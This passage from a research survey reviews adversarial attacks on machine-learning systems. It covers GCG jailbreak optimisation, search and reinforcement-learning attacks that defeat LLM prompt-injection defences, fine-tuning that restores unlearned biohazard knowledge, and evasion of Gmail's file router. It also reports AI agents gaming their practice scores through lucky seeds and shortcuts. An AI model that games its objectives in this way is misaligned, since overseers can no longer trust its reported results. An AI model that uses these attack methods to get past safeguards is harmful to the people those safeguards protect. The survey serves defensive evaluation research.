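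From this they conclude that the strongest attacks, which once came from white-box optimisation, now often come from human experts. Automated methods tend to produce gibberish, while people use persuasion, role play and long conversations, which are hard to express as a loss function. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments, so its conclusion is worth checking against newer ones.

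### How greedy coordinate gradient works

The best-known white-box attack on language models is *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper on transferable jailbreaks. It adds a string of tokens to a request and improves the string one token at a time. Let g be the gradient of the loss at one position's embedding. Replacing token a at that position with token b changes the loss by about

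g · (e_b − e_a),

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. One gradient calculation therefore gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. With 25 positions and 100,000 tokens, that is 2.5 million swaps, far too many to test individually. Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every swap from the gradient.
2. Shortlist the swaps that should lower the loss most.
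3. Run the model on a random sample from the shortlist and measure the real loss.
4. Keep the best swap and begin again.

The third step is there because the estimates are unreliable, as in the example with s = 3. This step also explains much of the method's success. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, GCG produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, a similar method that considers only one position per round, did so in 25. Two other gradient methods never did, so access to gradients was evidently of little use without a good search procedure.

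Some later experiments suggest that GCG's success comes almost entirely from the search. *May I have your Attention?* argues that the loss gradients add little to GCG. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) compared ordinary GCG with a version that picked the swaps at random. On a Qwen model, the random version did about as well and sometimes better. An attacker using that version would not need the model's parameters, but would still need its probabilities to measure the loss.

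*Claudini*, by contrast, supports gradient attacks. It compared 33 published attacks, giving each the same amount of computation to try to make five small open models output randomly chosen sequences of tokens. GCG, which uses gradients, reached an average loss of 4.4, where lower is better. The four gradient-free methods averaged between 10.5 and 15.7. One of them, RAILS, scored 13.0, although *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites it as matching gradient-based jailbreaks.

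Both results may be right, because the tasks differ. Very few inputs will make a model output one particular random sequence, so an attacker needs precise guidance. Many different texts might trick an agent into a harmful action, so a random search has a better chance of finding one. The *Claudini* test also removed some methods' jailbreaking features, which put those methods at a disadvantage.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

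Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did for language models what earlier re-tests had done for image classifiers. They took twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Nasr and colleagues drew on four kinds of attack:

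- Their gradient attack was GCG.
- In the *reinforcement learning* attack, a language model writes an attack, receives a score and tries again. Its parameters then change so that high-scoring attacks become more likely.
- In the search attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which of them to develop further. The attacking model's parameters stay the same.
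- For the human attack, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers ran only the attacks they expected to work best against each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time against the reinforcement learning attack. A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, and the search attack raised this to 96%.

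Against one defence, the trained attacker learned to get high scores without defeating it, the same scoring problem that worried Rando and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

They judge current gradient attacks on text to be unreliable and generally recommend search, trained attackers or people instead. Yet they ran GCG, a gradient attack, against only one defence, RPO, a protective prompt that its designers had also computed with gradients. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Their verdict therefore rests on experience and earlier literature, which describes gradient attacks as slow, expensive and difficult to tune. The experiments show that attackers can break these defences without gradients, but not that a gradient attack would have failed on the other eleven.

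Knowing a defence's design could help an attacker even without gradients. Search attacks got past MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. This supports the case for adaptive testing, though an attacker could learn the design from a published paper without seeing the model's parameters.

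The success rates also depended heavily on the model behind the defence. The table compares the search attack with a fixed attack template on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks such as handling messages and booking travel while an attacker plants instructions in the data the agent reads.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
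|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini appeared perfectly safe without a defence when tested only with the fixed template. Under search, it held out better without a defence than Gemini-2.5 Pro did with most defences. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. PIGuard helped both models, but Gemini-2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence.

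### People against search

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the competition and the search attack for 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them. In each of the 29, at least one human participant succeeded, although the participants did not know whether a defence was running.

The comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search algorithm had a single run of at most 800 queries. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so several attempts would probably have raised its score. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues add that people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

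In these results, one very good human attacker and one run of a good algorithm performed about equally well, while a large crowd found a successful attack for every scenario. A crowd brings variety, so a developer who wants to know whether any attack exists has good reason to pay for one. But the results don't compare people with white-box optimisation, because nobody ran GCG on the 29 scenarios, and no outsider could have run it on closed models such as GPT-5. The competition supports Rando and colleagues' view that human attackers remain valuable. Their stronger claim, that people now find worse failures than gradient methods do, still needs a test in which both attack the same open model with comparable effort.

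### AI agents that improve white-box attacks

Gradient attacks may also have looked weak because nobody had tuned them well. *Claudini* tested this by asking AI agents to write better attack algorithms. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in most of the experiments, started with the code and results of the 33 published methods. It then proposed a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computation to search for attack text, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times.

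The practice task was to make three small open models output random token sequences. Random targets have no meaning that an algorithm could exploit, so progress should reflect better optimisation. The researchers then tested the algorithms on targets the agent had not seen. As a baseline, they tuned the numerical settings of 25 of the published methods with Optuna, a standard program for this, using 100 trials each.

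The best agent-written algorithms averaged a loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned baseline. But one of these algorithms did slightly worse than untuned GCG on Llama-2-7B, a practice model.

The researchers next tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, which none of the agents had practised on. For each of 50 user requests, the attacker had to make the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of answering. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms by Opus 4.6 and by Kimi K2.6, an open model, succeeded every time, while the strongest tuned baseline succeeded on 82% of requests. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the two agents' algorithms reached 84% and 92%.

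This is a strong result for white-box attacks, because Meta-SecAlign's developers had trained it to resist prompt injection, and the algorithms worked on it despite being developed on unrelated models. The attacker still needed Meta-SecAlign's own gradients to compute each attack, so the result does not conflict with the evidence that finished attacks often fail to transfer between models.

The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG instead of the whole collection, its best practice loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, even though it could search the internet. The same change raised GPT-5.5's best loss from 1.06 to 6.03. Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mainly helped the search escape when it got stuck. The agents also sometimes cheated. In one run, Opus 4.6 ran out of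 real improvements and began searching for lucky random starting points, which improved its practice score but didn't help on new targets. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that met the practice goal without improving the optimiser, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison.

A more basic limitation is that *token forcing* rewards an algorithm for making the model output an exact sequence, while a real attacker usually wants a result, such as a leaked file or a usable set of instructions, and doesn't care about the wording. A model may output the required opening and then say nothing harmful, or it may do something harmful in words the attacker never specified. Zou and colleagues saw this difference in their tests on Vicuna-7B, where GCG produced harmful behaviour in 99 of 100 cases on one measure and the exact target text in 88 on another. The 100% on Meta-SecAlign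 is also not comparable with Nasr and colleagues' 96%, because their search attack had to make an agent carry out actions rather than output an exact sequence.

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive attacks developed in this way. That seems reasonable for open models, since the test is automatic and its successes are easy to verify. The test would miss attacks that depend on persuasion or a long conversation, because the optimiser only looks for a short string that produces a fixed answer.

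### Attacking activations and weights

An evaluator who can see inside a model can also change its internal numbers directly, which avoids the difficulty with tokens. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, call this *model tampering*. Some of their attacks slightly change the embeddings or the *activations*, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. These numbers vary continuously, so the gradient methods that work on images work here too. Other attacks alter the parameters, also called weights, by deleting some or by *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training.

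Anyone can tamper with a model whose weights are public, so a tampering test measures a real threat. Users of a closed chatbot cannot change its weights or activations, but Che and colleagues asked whether tampering could still help predict what those users might achieve with prompts nobody has thought of yet. They compare such testing to designing a building for loads several times greater than it will carry.

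Their main experiment used *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. Saving each method's model at eight points and adding one published model gave them 65 models. They attacked each with five input attacks, including GCG, and six kinds of tampering, then gave it a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. These are results for the original model and the best version from four of the methods:

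| Model | Score before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back most of the knowledge that representation rerouting had seemed, judging by the input attacks alone, to remove almost completely. Very brief fine-tuning was enough, which suggests that the model still contained the knowledge and did not simply relearn it. TAR resisted tampering best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluent text.

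On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with an input attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the team members who worked with the institute knew the method. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

In practice, fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of what input attacks could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since there were five exceptions. The estimate can also be too cautious to be useful. Input attacks raised the rerouted model's score by two points, while fine-tuning raised it by about forty. A developer who offers the model only through a chat window can't tell from those figures whether the real danger is closer to two points or to forty.

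Milder tampering was a better guide to which models were more vulnerable. Models that were easier to break by changing embeddings or activations, by deleting weights, or by fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to be easier to break with input attacks. These relationships were weaker for the secret attack, for which only deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text still gave a clear signal. Che and colleagues also used some attacks to predict the worst result that input attacks would produce on each model. With four input attacks as predictors, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.77. When they could also choose tampering attacks, it was 0.83. This raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%, a useful gain that still left almost a third unexplained.

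The evidence on jailbreaks is thinner. Che and colleagues tested nine models, and fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks. With so few models, they found no clear evidence that the success of tampering predicted the success of the ordinary input attacks, though it correlated well with the success of a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. All the models in both experiments descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so larger or differently trained models may behave differently. Che and colleagues also caution that tampering and prompts may work through different mechanisms inside the model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences into a standard toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat these comparisons on other models.

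## Systems in use: case studies, surveys and incident records

Most experiments with white-box attacks test a model by itself. In a product, other software decides which inputs reach the model and what happens to its answers, so fooling the model may achieve nothing, or it may get an attacker past the whole system. Outsiders can seldom examine a product closely enough to find out which. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes what researchers found when Google let them examine Gmail.

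### Gmail's file router

Gmail first runs a fast scan of attachments for signatures of known malware. Other software then identifies each file's type and passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. Magika, one of the programs that identify file types, is a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes of a file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and chooses among 113 types. According to Google, its specialised document scanners examined 11% more files with Magika than with the earlier rules.

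Gmail uses Magika to identify a file's type so that the file goes to the right malware scanner. Magika doesn't decide whether the file is malicious, but if it mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner for Windows programs, and the attacker no longer has to fool the PDF scanner. Magika's developers had said openly that they did not design it to withstand attacks, but Gmail added it because it identified many file types more accurately than the older tools.

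Google had also published Magika as open-source software. Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the same version, so they sent sample files through Gmail and compared its behaviour with the public model's. They found that Gmail used the published parameters. Anyone could therefore compute exact gradients for a component of a closed commercial system without breaking into it.

With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues adapted GCG, the gradient attack on language models, to choose which bytes of a file to change. They measured the size of each attack by the number of bytes changed (an L0 budget). A malware author doesn't need to keep this number small, so the researchers used it only to show how hard the attack was and to compare defences.

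The first test of Magika did not require the altered files to still open, and changing 5 bytes was enough to mislead it in 90% of cases. The second test covered seven common formats and allowed changes only in places that do not affect what a file does, such as comments. There the attack needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and it always succeeded when the number of bytes was unlimited. The two tests used different sets of files, so the comparison is rough, but keeping the files working evidently made the attack harder without preventing it.

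The 90% figure is the rate at which Magika chose the wrong file type, not the rate at which malware got through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues describe one proof of concept against the whole system, in which Gmail delivered an altered malicious PDF to an account they controlled. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise, and they also had to get past rules that block or route attachments by file name. Some recipients' computers might not have opened the delivered file without help. The experiment shows that an attacker could get past the whole system under those conditions, but it does not measure how often the attack would work.

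### How Gmail repaired it

To test whether replacing the published parameters would protect Magika, Nasr and colleagues retrained it from a different random starting point and treated the new parameters as secret. Attacks that changed 10 bytes and were computed on one retrained model succeeded on another only 35% of the time. But training several substitute models and looking for changes that made all of them misclassify the file brought the success rate close to that of a white-box attack. Hiding which parts of the file the model reads also failed, because attackers who trained enough substitutes, each with a different guess about those parts, could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

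Adversarial training against changes of 10 bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Even a two-point loss affects many files in a service as large as Gmail. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time.

The defence Google adopted scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It applies a single round of AES, a standard encryption method, to blocks of 16 bytes, and the network learns to recognise file types from the scrambled version. An attacker can train a substitute with another key, but the same change to a file then alters each network's input differently, so the substitute's gradients are a poor guide to the deployed network's weaknesses. Full encryption, which uses at least ten rounds, would hide the patterns the network needs,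 but one round leaves enough of them intact and adds less than a microsecond per file.

Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who trained 512 substitutes with different keys and could change 50 bytes. The attack succeeded 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary mistakes, since changing that many bytes at random also causes errors. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

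The repaired network would probably still do badly in a white-box test, because an attacker with the parameters and the key can still compute gradients. By RobustBench's standards, the defence may have added very little robustness. It helps against the attackers it was meant for because they have only the public model. An attacker who can test many files against Gmail unnoticed remains a threat. The published test was run by the defence's own designers, as were the tests of many image defences that later failed.

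### Stickers on road signs

The Gmail researchers could put exact bytes into the system, but someone attacking a car's vision has to alter a physical object, which the camera records from a changing distance and angle.

The best-known experiment appears in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had computed the pattern from the gradients of their own sign classifier, using photographs taken under varied conditions. The classifier mistook the stop sign for a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

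Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, photographed printed adversarial images from different distances and angles, and a network classified most of the photographs correctly. They argued that a car would misread an altered sign only within a small range of distances. This was a fair objection to attacks computed for a single view. Eykholt and colleagues partly answered it by optimising their attack for many views at once, much as the EOT method averages over random transformations.

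Another problem was that their classifier received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first. Lu and colleagues reported that standard object detectors still recognised the stickered sign. Eykholt's team then designed stickers to fool the YOLOv2 detector, which missed the stop sign in 63.5% of frames outdoors. Both teams were right about the attacks they had tested, but the failure of one sticker design did not show that a better one would fail too.

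*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks on the commercial sign-recognition systems in production cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not work on other systems, so overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested.

One likely reason is that many commercial systems, once they have recognised a sign, keep that result for some distance, even if the camera misreads the sign in later frames. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the system in every frame until the car has passed, while fooling it briefly may be enough to create a false sign.

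The share of frames fooled, the usual measure in research, can greatly overstate attacks that hide a sign and understate attacks that make a nonexistent one appear. Suppose a car takes 10 usable pictures of a sign, and an attack hides the sign in 63.5% of pictures, independently each time. The chance that the car misses it in all 10 is 0.635¹⁰, or about 1%. If another attack makes a nonexistent sign appear in only 5% of pictures, again independently, the chance that it appears at least once in 10 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice, 1% is too low and 40% too high, because consecutive pictures look alike and a system may need several detections before it accepts a sign.

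Whether an accepted error causes harm depends on the rest of the car and on the driver. A driver who sees the stop sign can brake whatever the display shows, but a self-driving car that relies on the camera alone doesn't have that protection.

### What attackers do to a phishing detector

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. The claim that criminals rarely do the same comes mainly from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and industry practitioners. The paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar where some industry participants kept saying that "real attackers guess".

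Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm, and found no incidents that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing samples, which left human experts to review them.

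Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found that they had got past the company's modern neural network with simple tricks that attackers have used for decades. They found no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

However, the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. It may include attacks that stopped as soon as they crossed the detector's threshold, but a white-box attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless would never have reached the experts. The sample therefore provides reasonable evidence about attacks that barely succeed, but almost none about attacks that succeed completely.

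The sample is also small. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if 100 pages drawn at random from the 9,000 included no gradient attacks, the true share could still be as high as 3% with 95% confidence, or 270 pages a month. Gradient attacks could be a small share of the total and still be numerous enough to matter to the company.

A phishing page also has to deceive a person, so an attack that evades the detector but leaves the page looking wrong may still earn the attacker nothing. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people screenshots, including real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The participants did not know that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most of them, including people with expertise in computing, while others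 were easy to recognise. Most of the hundreds of pages supplied by the company behind the detector were poorly made.

### Layers, feedback and the attacker's time

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that send many test messages to learn how the system responds. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last, which few events reach. A gradient attack on the deep learning model there would not help a spammer whom an earlier layer had already blocked. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may not know which message caused a block or whether machine learning was involved.

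Their third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team submitted first and used 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an algorithm. Researchers usually measure the efficiency of a black-box attack by its number of queries, and the winner was almost twice as efficient by that measure, but an attacker who has to pay for working hours might have preferred the team that submitted first.

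Research papers seldom count such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of the cost measurements included human effort. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that criminals would need engineers to build a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, and that this would be more expensive than computing an adversarial example.

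Computing a white-box attack may take minutes, but an attacker also has to find out which model the target uses, get past the system's other defenses and repeat the attack after defenders have seen it. This weakens the common argument that white-box attacks should be taken seriously because they are easy once someone has the model.

### How many companies give outsiders enough access

Companies know what access they allow, although nobody can see how often attackers succeed in secret. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run between April and July 2023, of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Each participant answered questions about one project and what a third party could see or change in it.

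Only 4.1% of the projects, about 11 of the 271, met the conditions for a white-box evasion attack, which are that an outsider can obtain the model and also send it inputs. When Grosse and colleagues dropped the need to obtain the model, the figure rose to 34.6%. They also compared the number of queries that companies permit with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

| Queries open to a third party | Share of practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
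|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
| No limit | 16% | – |

The remaining practitioners did not answer. Most of the attacks fall in a query range that few companies use as their limit, because companies tend to either restrict access heavily or leave it unlimited. An attacker with unlimited queries has less need for the model's parameters, since they can use repeated queries in place of the gradient. Critics of white-box research can reasonably use the survey to argue that black-box attacks deserve more attention.

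The survey does not show that 96% of systems are safe from white-box attack, because its participants were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, and could report only the access they knew about. Before Nasr and colleagues sent their test files, few people outside Google could have known that Gmail ran the public version of Magika. The survey also gives each project equal weight, so a model that screens email for a very large number of people would count the same as a small company's prototype. Participants who skipped a question remain in the total, which makes the percentages somewhat lower than they would be among those who answered.

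Partial access appears to be much more common. In response to another question, nearly half the participants (48.1%) said that they fine-tune a third-party model on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a closely related surrogate for the deployed one. This is a reason to test such systems, but it does not prove that attacks on them would work, because experiments on transfer have given very different results for related models.

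### Eight cases from the incident record

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed cases that others had presented as real-world attacks. They took most of these from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. They left out cases with no second source and cases in which people had used no algorithm, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. They then added some well-known academic attacks, for a total of eight cases.

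| Case | Access, as Raff and colleagues classify it | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting malware past the Cylance antivirus program | White-box | Security researchers, who disclosed it |
| Exposed code and data of a facial recognition service | White-box | Outsiders found the leak; no known attack |
| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | White-box | Academics |
| A sound that defeats speaker verification | White-box | Academics |
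| A copy of Proofpoint's spam filter, used to evade the original | Gray-box | Security researchers, who disclosed it |
| Deepfakes that passed a Chinese tax office's identity check | Black-box | Criminals, who took $77 million |
| Copying a translation model by querying it | Black-box | Academics |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | Black-box | Microsoft, which denied it |

The tax fraud is the only clear crime in the table, and the criminals used stolen photographs and faked video instead of a model's gradients. None of the four white-box cases involved a known malicious attack. Raff and colleagues excluded attacks that people carried out by hand, which made sophisticated attacks more likely to dominate their sample, yet they still found no criminal who had used one. Eight cases are too few to estimate how common any kind of attack is, and a catalogue can include only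 attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

Cylance is the most instructive white-box case because the access was realistic. Anyone could buy the antivirus program and take it apart. Researchers who did so found that it treated certain strings of text as a sign of harmless software. Raff and colleagues think robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies there. For most other cases, they recommend ordinary measures, such as a second form of identification or human checks on a sample of the model's decisions.

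They judge white-box evasion to be generally impractical because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan inside a hospital's computers could change the patient's record instead. They name two exceptions: a company that has already suffered a data theft, and a product that ships the model to its users.

### When robustness is worth its price

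Raff and colleagues support their advice with a break-even calculation much like the one for Mądry and colleagues' network. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack defeats the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on everything else. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

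z < A · p.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company can accept a drop in accuracy of at most 0.95 percentage points. Robust CIFAR-10 networks lost far more under L∞ training, an average of 7.9 points.

The answer changes if an attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. Suppose it costs r times as much. The two models then cost the same when

r = z(1 − p) / (p(A − z)).

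If one input in a thousand is an attack and z is 7.9 points, r is about 91. That is far too high for a photo album, but perhaps not for a bank, where an ordinary error may delay a payment but a successful attack may empty an account.

The calculation favors robust models, since even the best ones do much worse under attack than on ordinary inputs. But Raff and colleagues are too pessimistic about computation. They estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues estimate about nine times as much for a standard ten-step attack. The extra computation is therefore a weaker objection to robust training than the loss of accuracy.

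### Network traffic that has to remain valid

The argument that gradient attacks are impractical is especially common in research on network intrusion detection. An intrusion detector monitors the traffic between computers and flags connections that look like attacks. It usually works from summary figures for each connection, such as packet count, total bytes and average packet size.

These figures depend on one another. Suppose a connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes per packet. Following the gradient might mean raising the total to 6,000 and lowering the average to 400 while keeping 10 packets. No real traffic could have those figures, because 6,000 bytes in 10 packets is an average of 600. The attacker could add 10 packets of 100 bytes each, which gives 20 packets, 6,000 bytes and an average of 300, but those figures may not fool the model. The altered traffic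 must also still do its damage. Some researchers change the summary figures directly, so they may report a successful attack that nobody could carry out.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that the attacks are even less practical against dynamic systems, whose models change over time. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that retraining can leave an attacker with an example computed for a model no longer in use. Other researchers have proposed ways to generate realistic adversarial traffic, so the rules of valid traffic do not make evasion impossible.

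*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detection systems, because attackers cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, operators do not design these systems for outsiders to query, and the features constrain one another. It describes the most practical attacks as simple changes made without knowledge of the model. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks in this setting and achieve little.

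The argument from access is stronger than the argument from constraints. Files have strict formats too, and the Gmail researchers still found enough places they could change harmlessly. They could use exact gradients to find those places because Google had published the model. An attacker has much less information about an intrusion detector that a company builds itself and keeps private. If the company instead installs a widely sold product, an attacker may be able to buy a copy, as happened with Cylance.

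The claim that no real attacker has used gradients against intrusion detectors also needs care. The 2023 paper takes its version from Apruzzese and colleagues and acknowledges that their work was not mainly about intrusion detection, so its repetition of the claim is not new evidence.

### What an empty record can show

Defenders of white-box research reply that a successful evasion is hard to see. A detector that wrongly accepts a file normally raises no alarm, and an analyst who later finds the file may not be able to tell how its maker chose the bytes. Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They call proving that gradient attacks never happen a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody could be expected to give. They also ask for research on forensic methods for recognising adversarial examples after the event.

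Asking the companies does not solve the problem. Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use.

Poor detection is only a partial explanation, though. Weak monitoring should also hide simple attacks, yet analysts find many of those. They found old tricks in the phishing company's queue but no gradient attacks. Most likely, gradient attacks were much rarer than simple ones among the pages the queue could catch. How common they are elsewhere is unknown.

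The defenders' better argument is that access can change easily. Google had good reasons to publish Magika, but doing so made part of Gmail a white-box target. Cylance's customers had its detector on their own computers. In such cases an attacker doesn't need a stolen file or an insider, so a threat model that rules out full access is wrong.

Kerckhoffs' principle gives security engineers a further reason to assume that attackers know the design. The Gmail experiments show why the principle is sensible. When Nasr and colleagues hid which bytes the model read, an attacker could narrow down the limited number of plausible choices by watching how the system responded to test files. A secret key is much harder to guess, because even the shortest AES key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. If someone steals the key, Google can change it and retrain the model. The researchers therefore let their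 simulated attacker know the whole method except the key and other secret details of the training.

Kerckhoffs' principle allows a model's parameters to be among the secrets, provided that the defender keeps them secret and can replace them, so it does not require every deployed model to withstand an attacker who has them. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences against attackers with limited knowledge are valuable because such attackers are more common. Google's repair is a defence of that kind, though a white-box attack was still the best way to discover that Gmail needed one.

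*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers who claim a security benefit to base their threat model on what attackers do to a real system. Spammers, for example, misspell suspicious words, and a filter that copes with those misspellings is useful even though it will still fail in the worst case. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds in a footnote that research on very small changes to inputs can be worthwhile as basic science. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

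Attackers' choice of method also depends on which alternatives work. Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option as companies improve their ordinary security, and they advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to prepare first. Nasr and colleagues believe this was already true of Gmail's router, because misleading Magika was easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Raff and colleagues think disguising malware is generally easier, because criminals can use ready-made tools that hide a program's contents without any machine learning. Neither team measured how long a competent criminal would need for each method.

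## Ethics and law: publishing attacks, granting access and testing where safety matters

Publishing an attack saves criminals the time of working it out themselves. Researchers still publish attacks, often with working code, because people rely on defences that look safe but are not. Thermometer encoding, for example, looked safe until Athalye and colleagues published their attack on it. The objection to publishing code is that it also reaches people who could not have written it.

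Experiments with AI agents give some indirect evidence of how much the code helps such people. A published attack barely helped the agents in *AutoAdvExBench*, but in *Claudini*, Opus 4.6 did far better with the code of all the published methods than with GCG alone, although it could look up the others online. A tidy collection of working code evidently helped the agent much more than being able to look the methods up. An author who worries about misuse may therefore reduce the risk by describing an attack without releasing a polished tool, at least while rebuilding the tool takes skill.

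### When publication is worth the risk

Whether to publish an attack depends on what an attacker gains, whether a fix exists and how quickly it can follow. Publishing an attack on an academic defence that no product uses is easy to justify, because it gives a criminal almost nothing and stops other researchers from building on a failed idea. Gmail's file router was in live use, so publishing an attack on it carried a real risk, but a fix existed and Google deployed it.

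Deciding whether to publish an attack is hardest when the flaw has no good fix. A software company can often correct the faulty code and send out an update, but a trained model has no faulty line to correct, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of parameters together. The developer can train the model on the published attack, but this may block only those particular inputs and leave the underlying weakness in place. If the parameters are public, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

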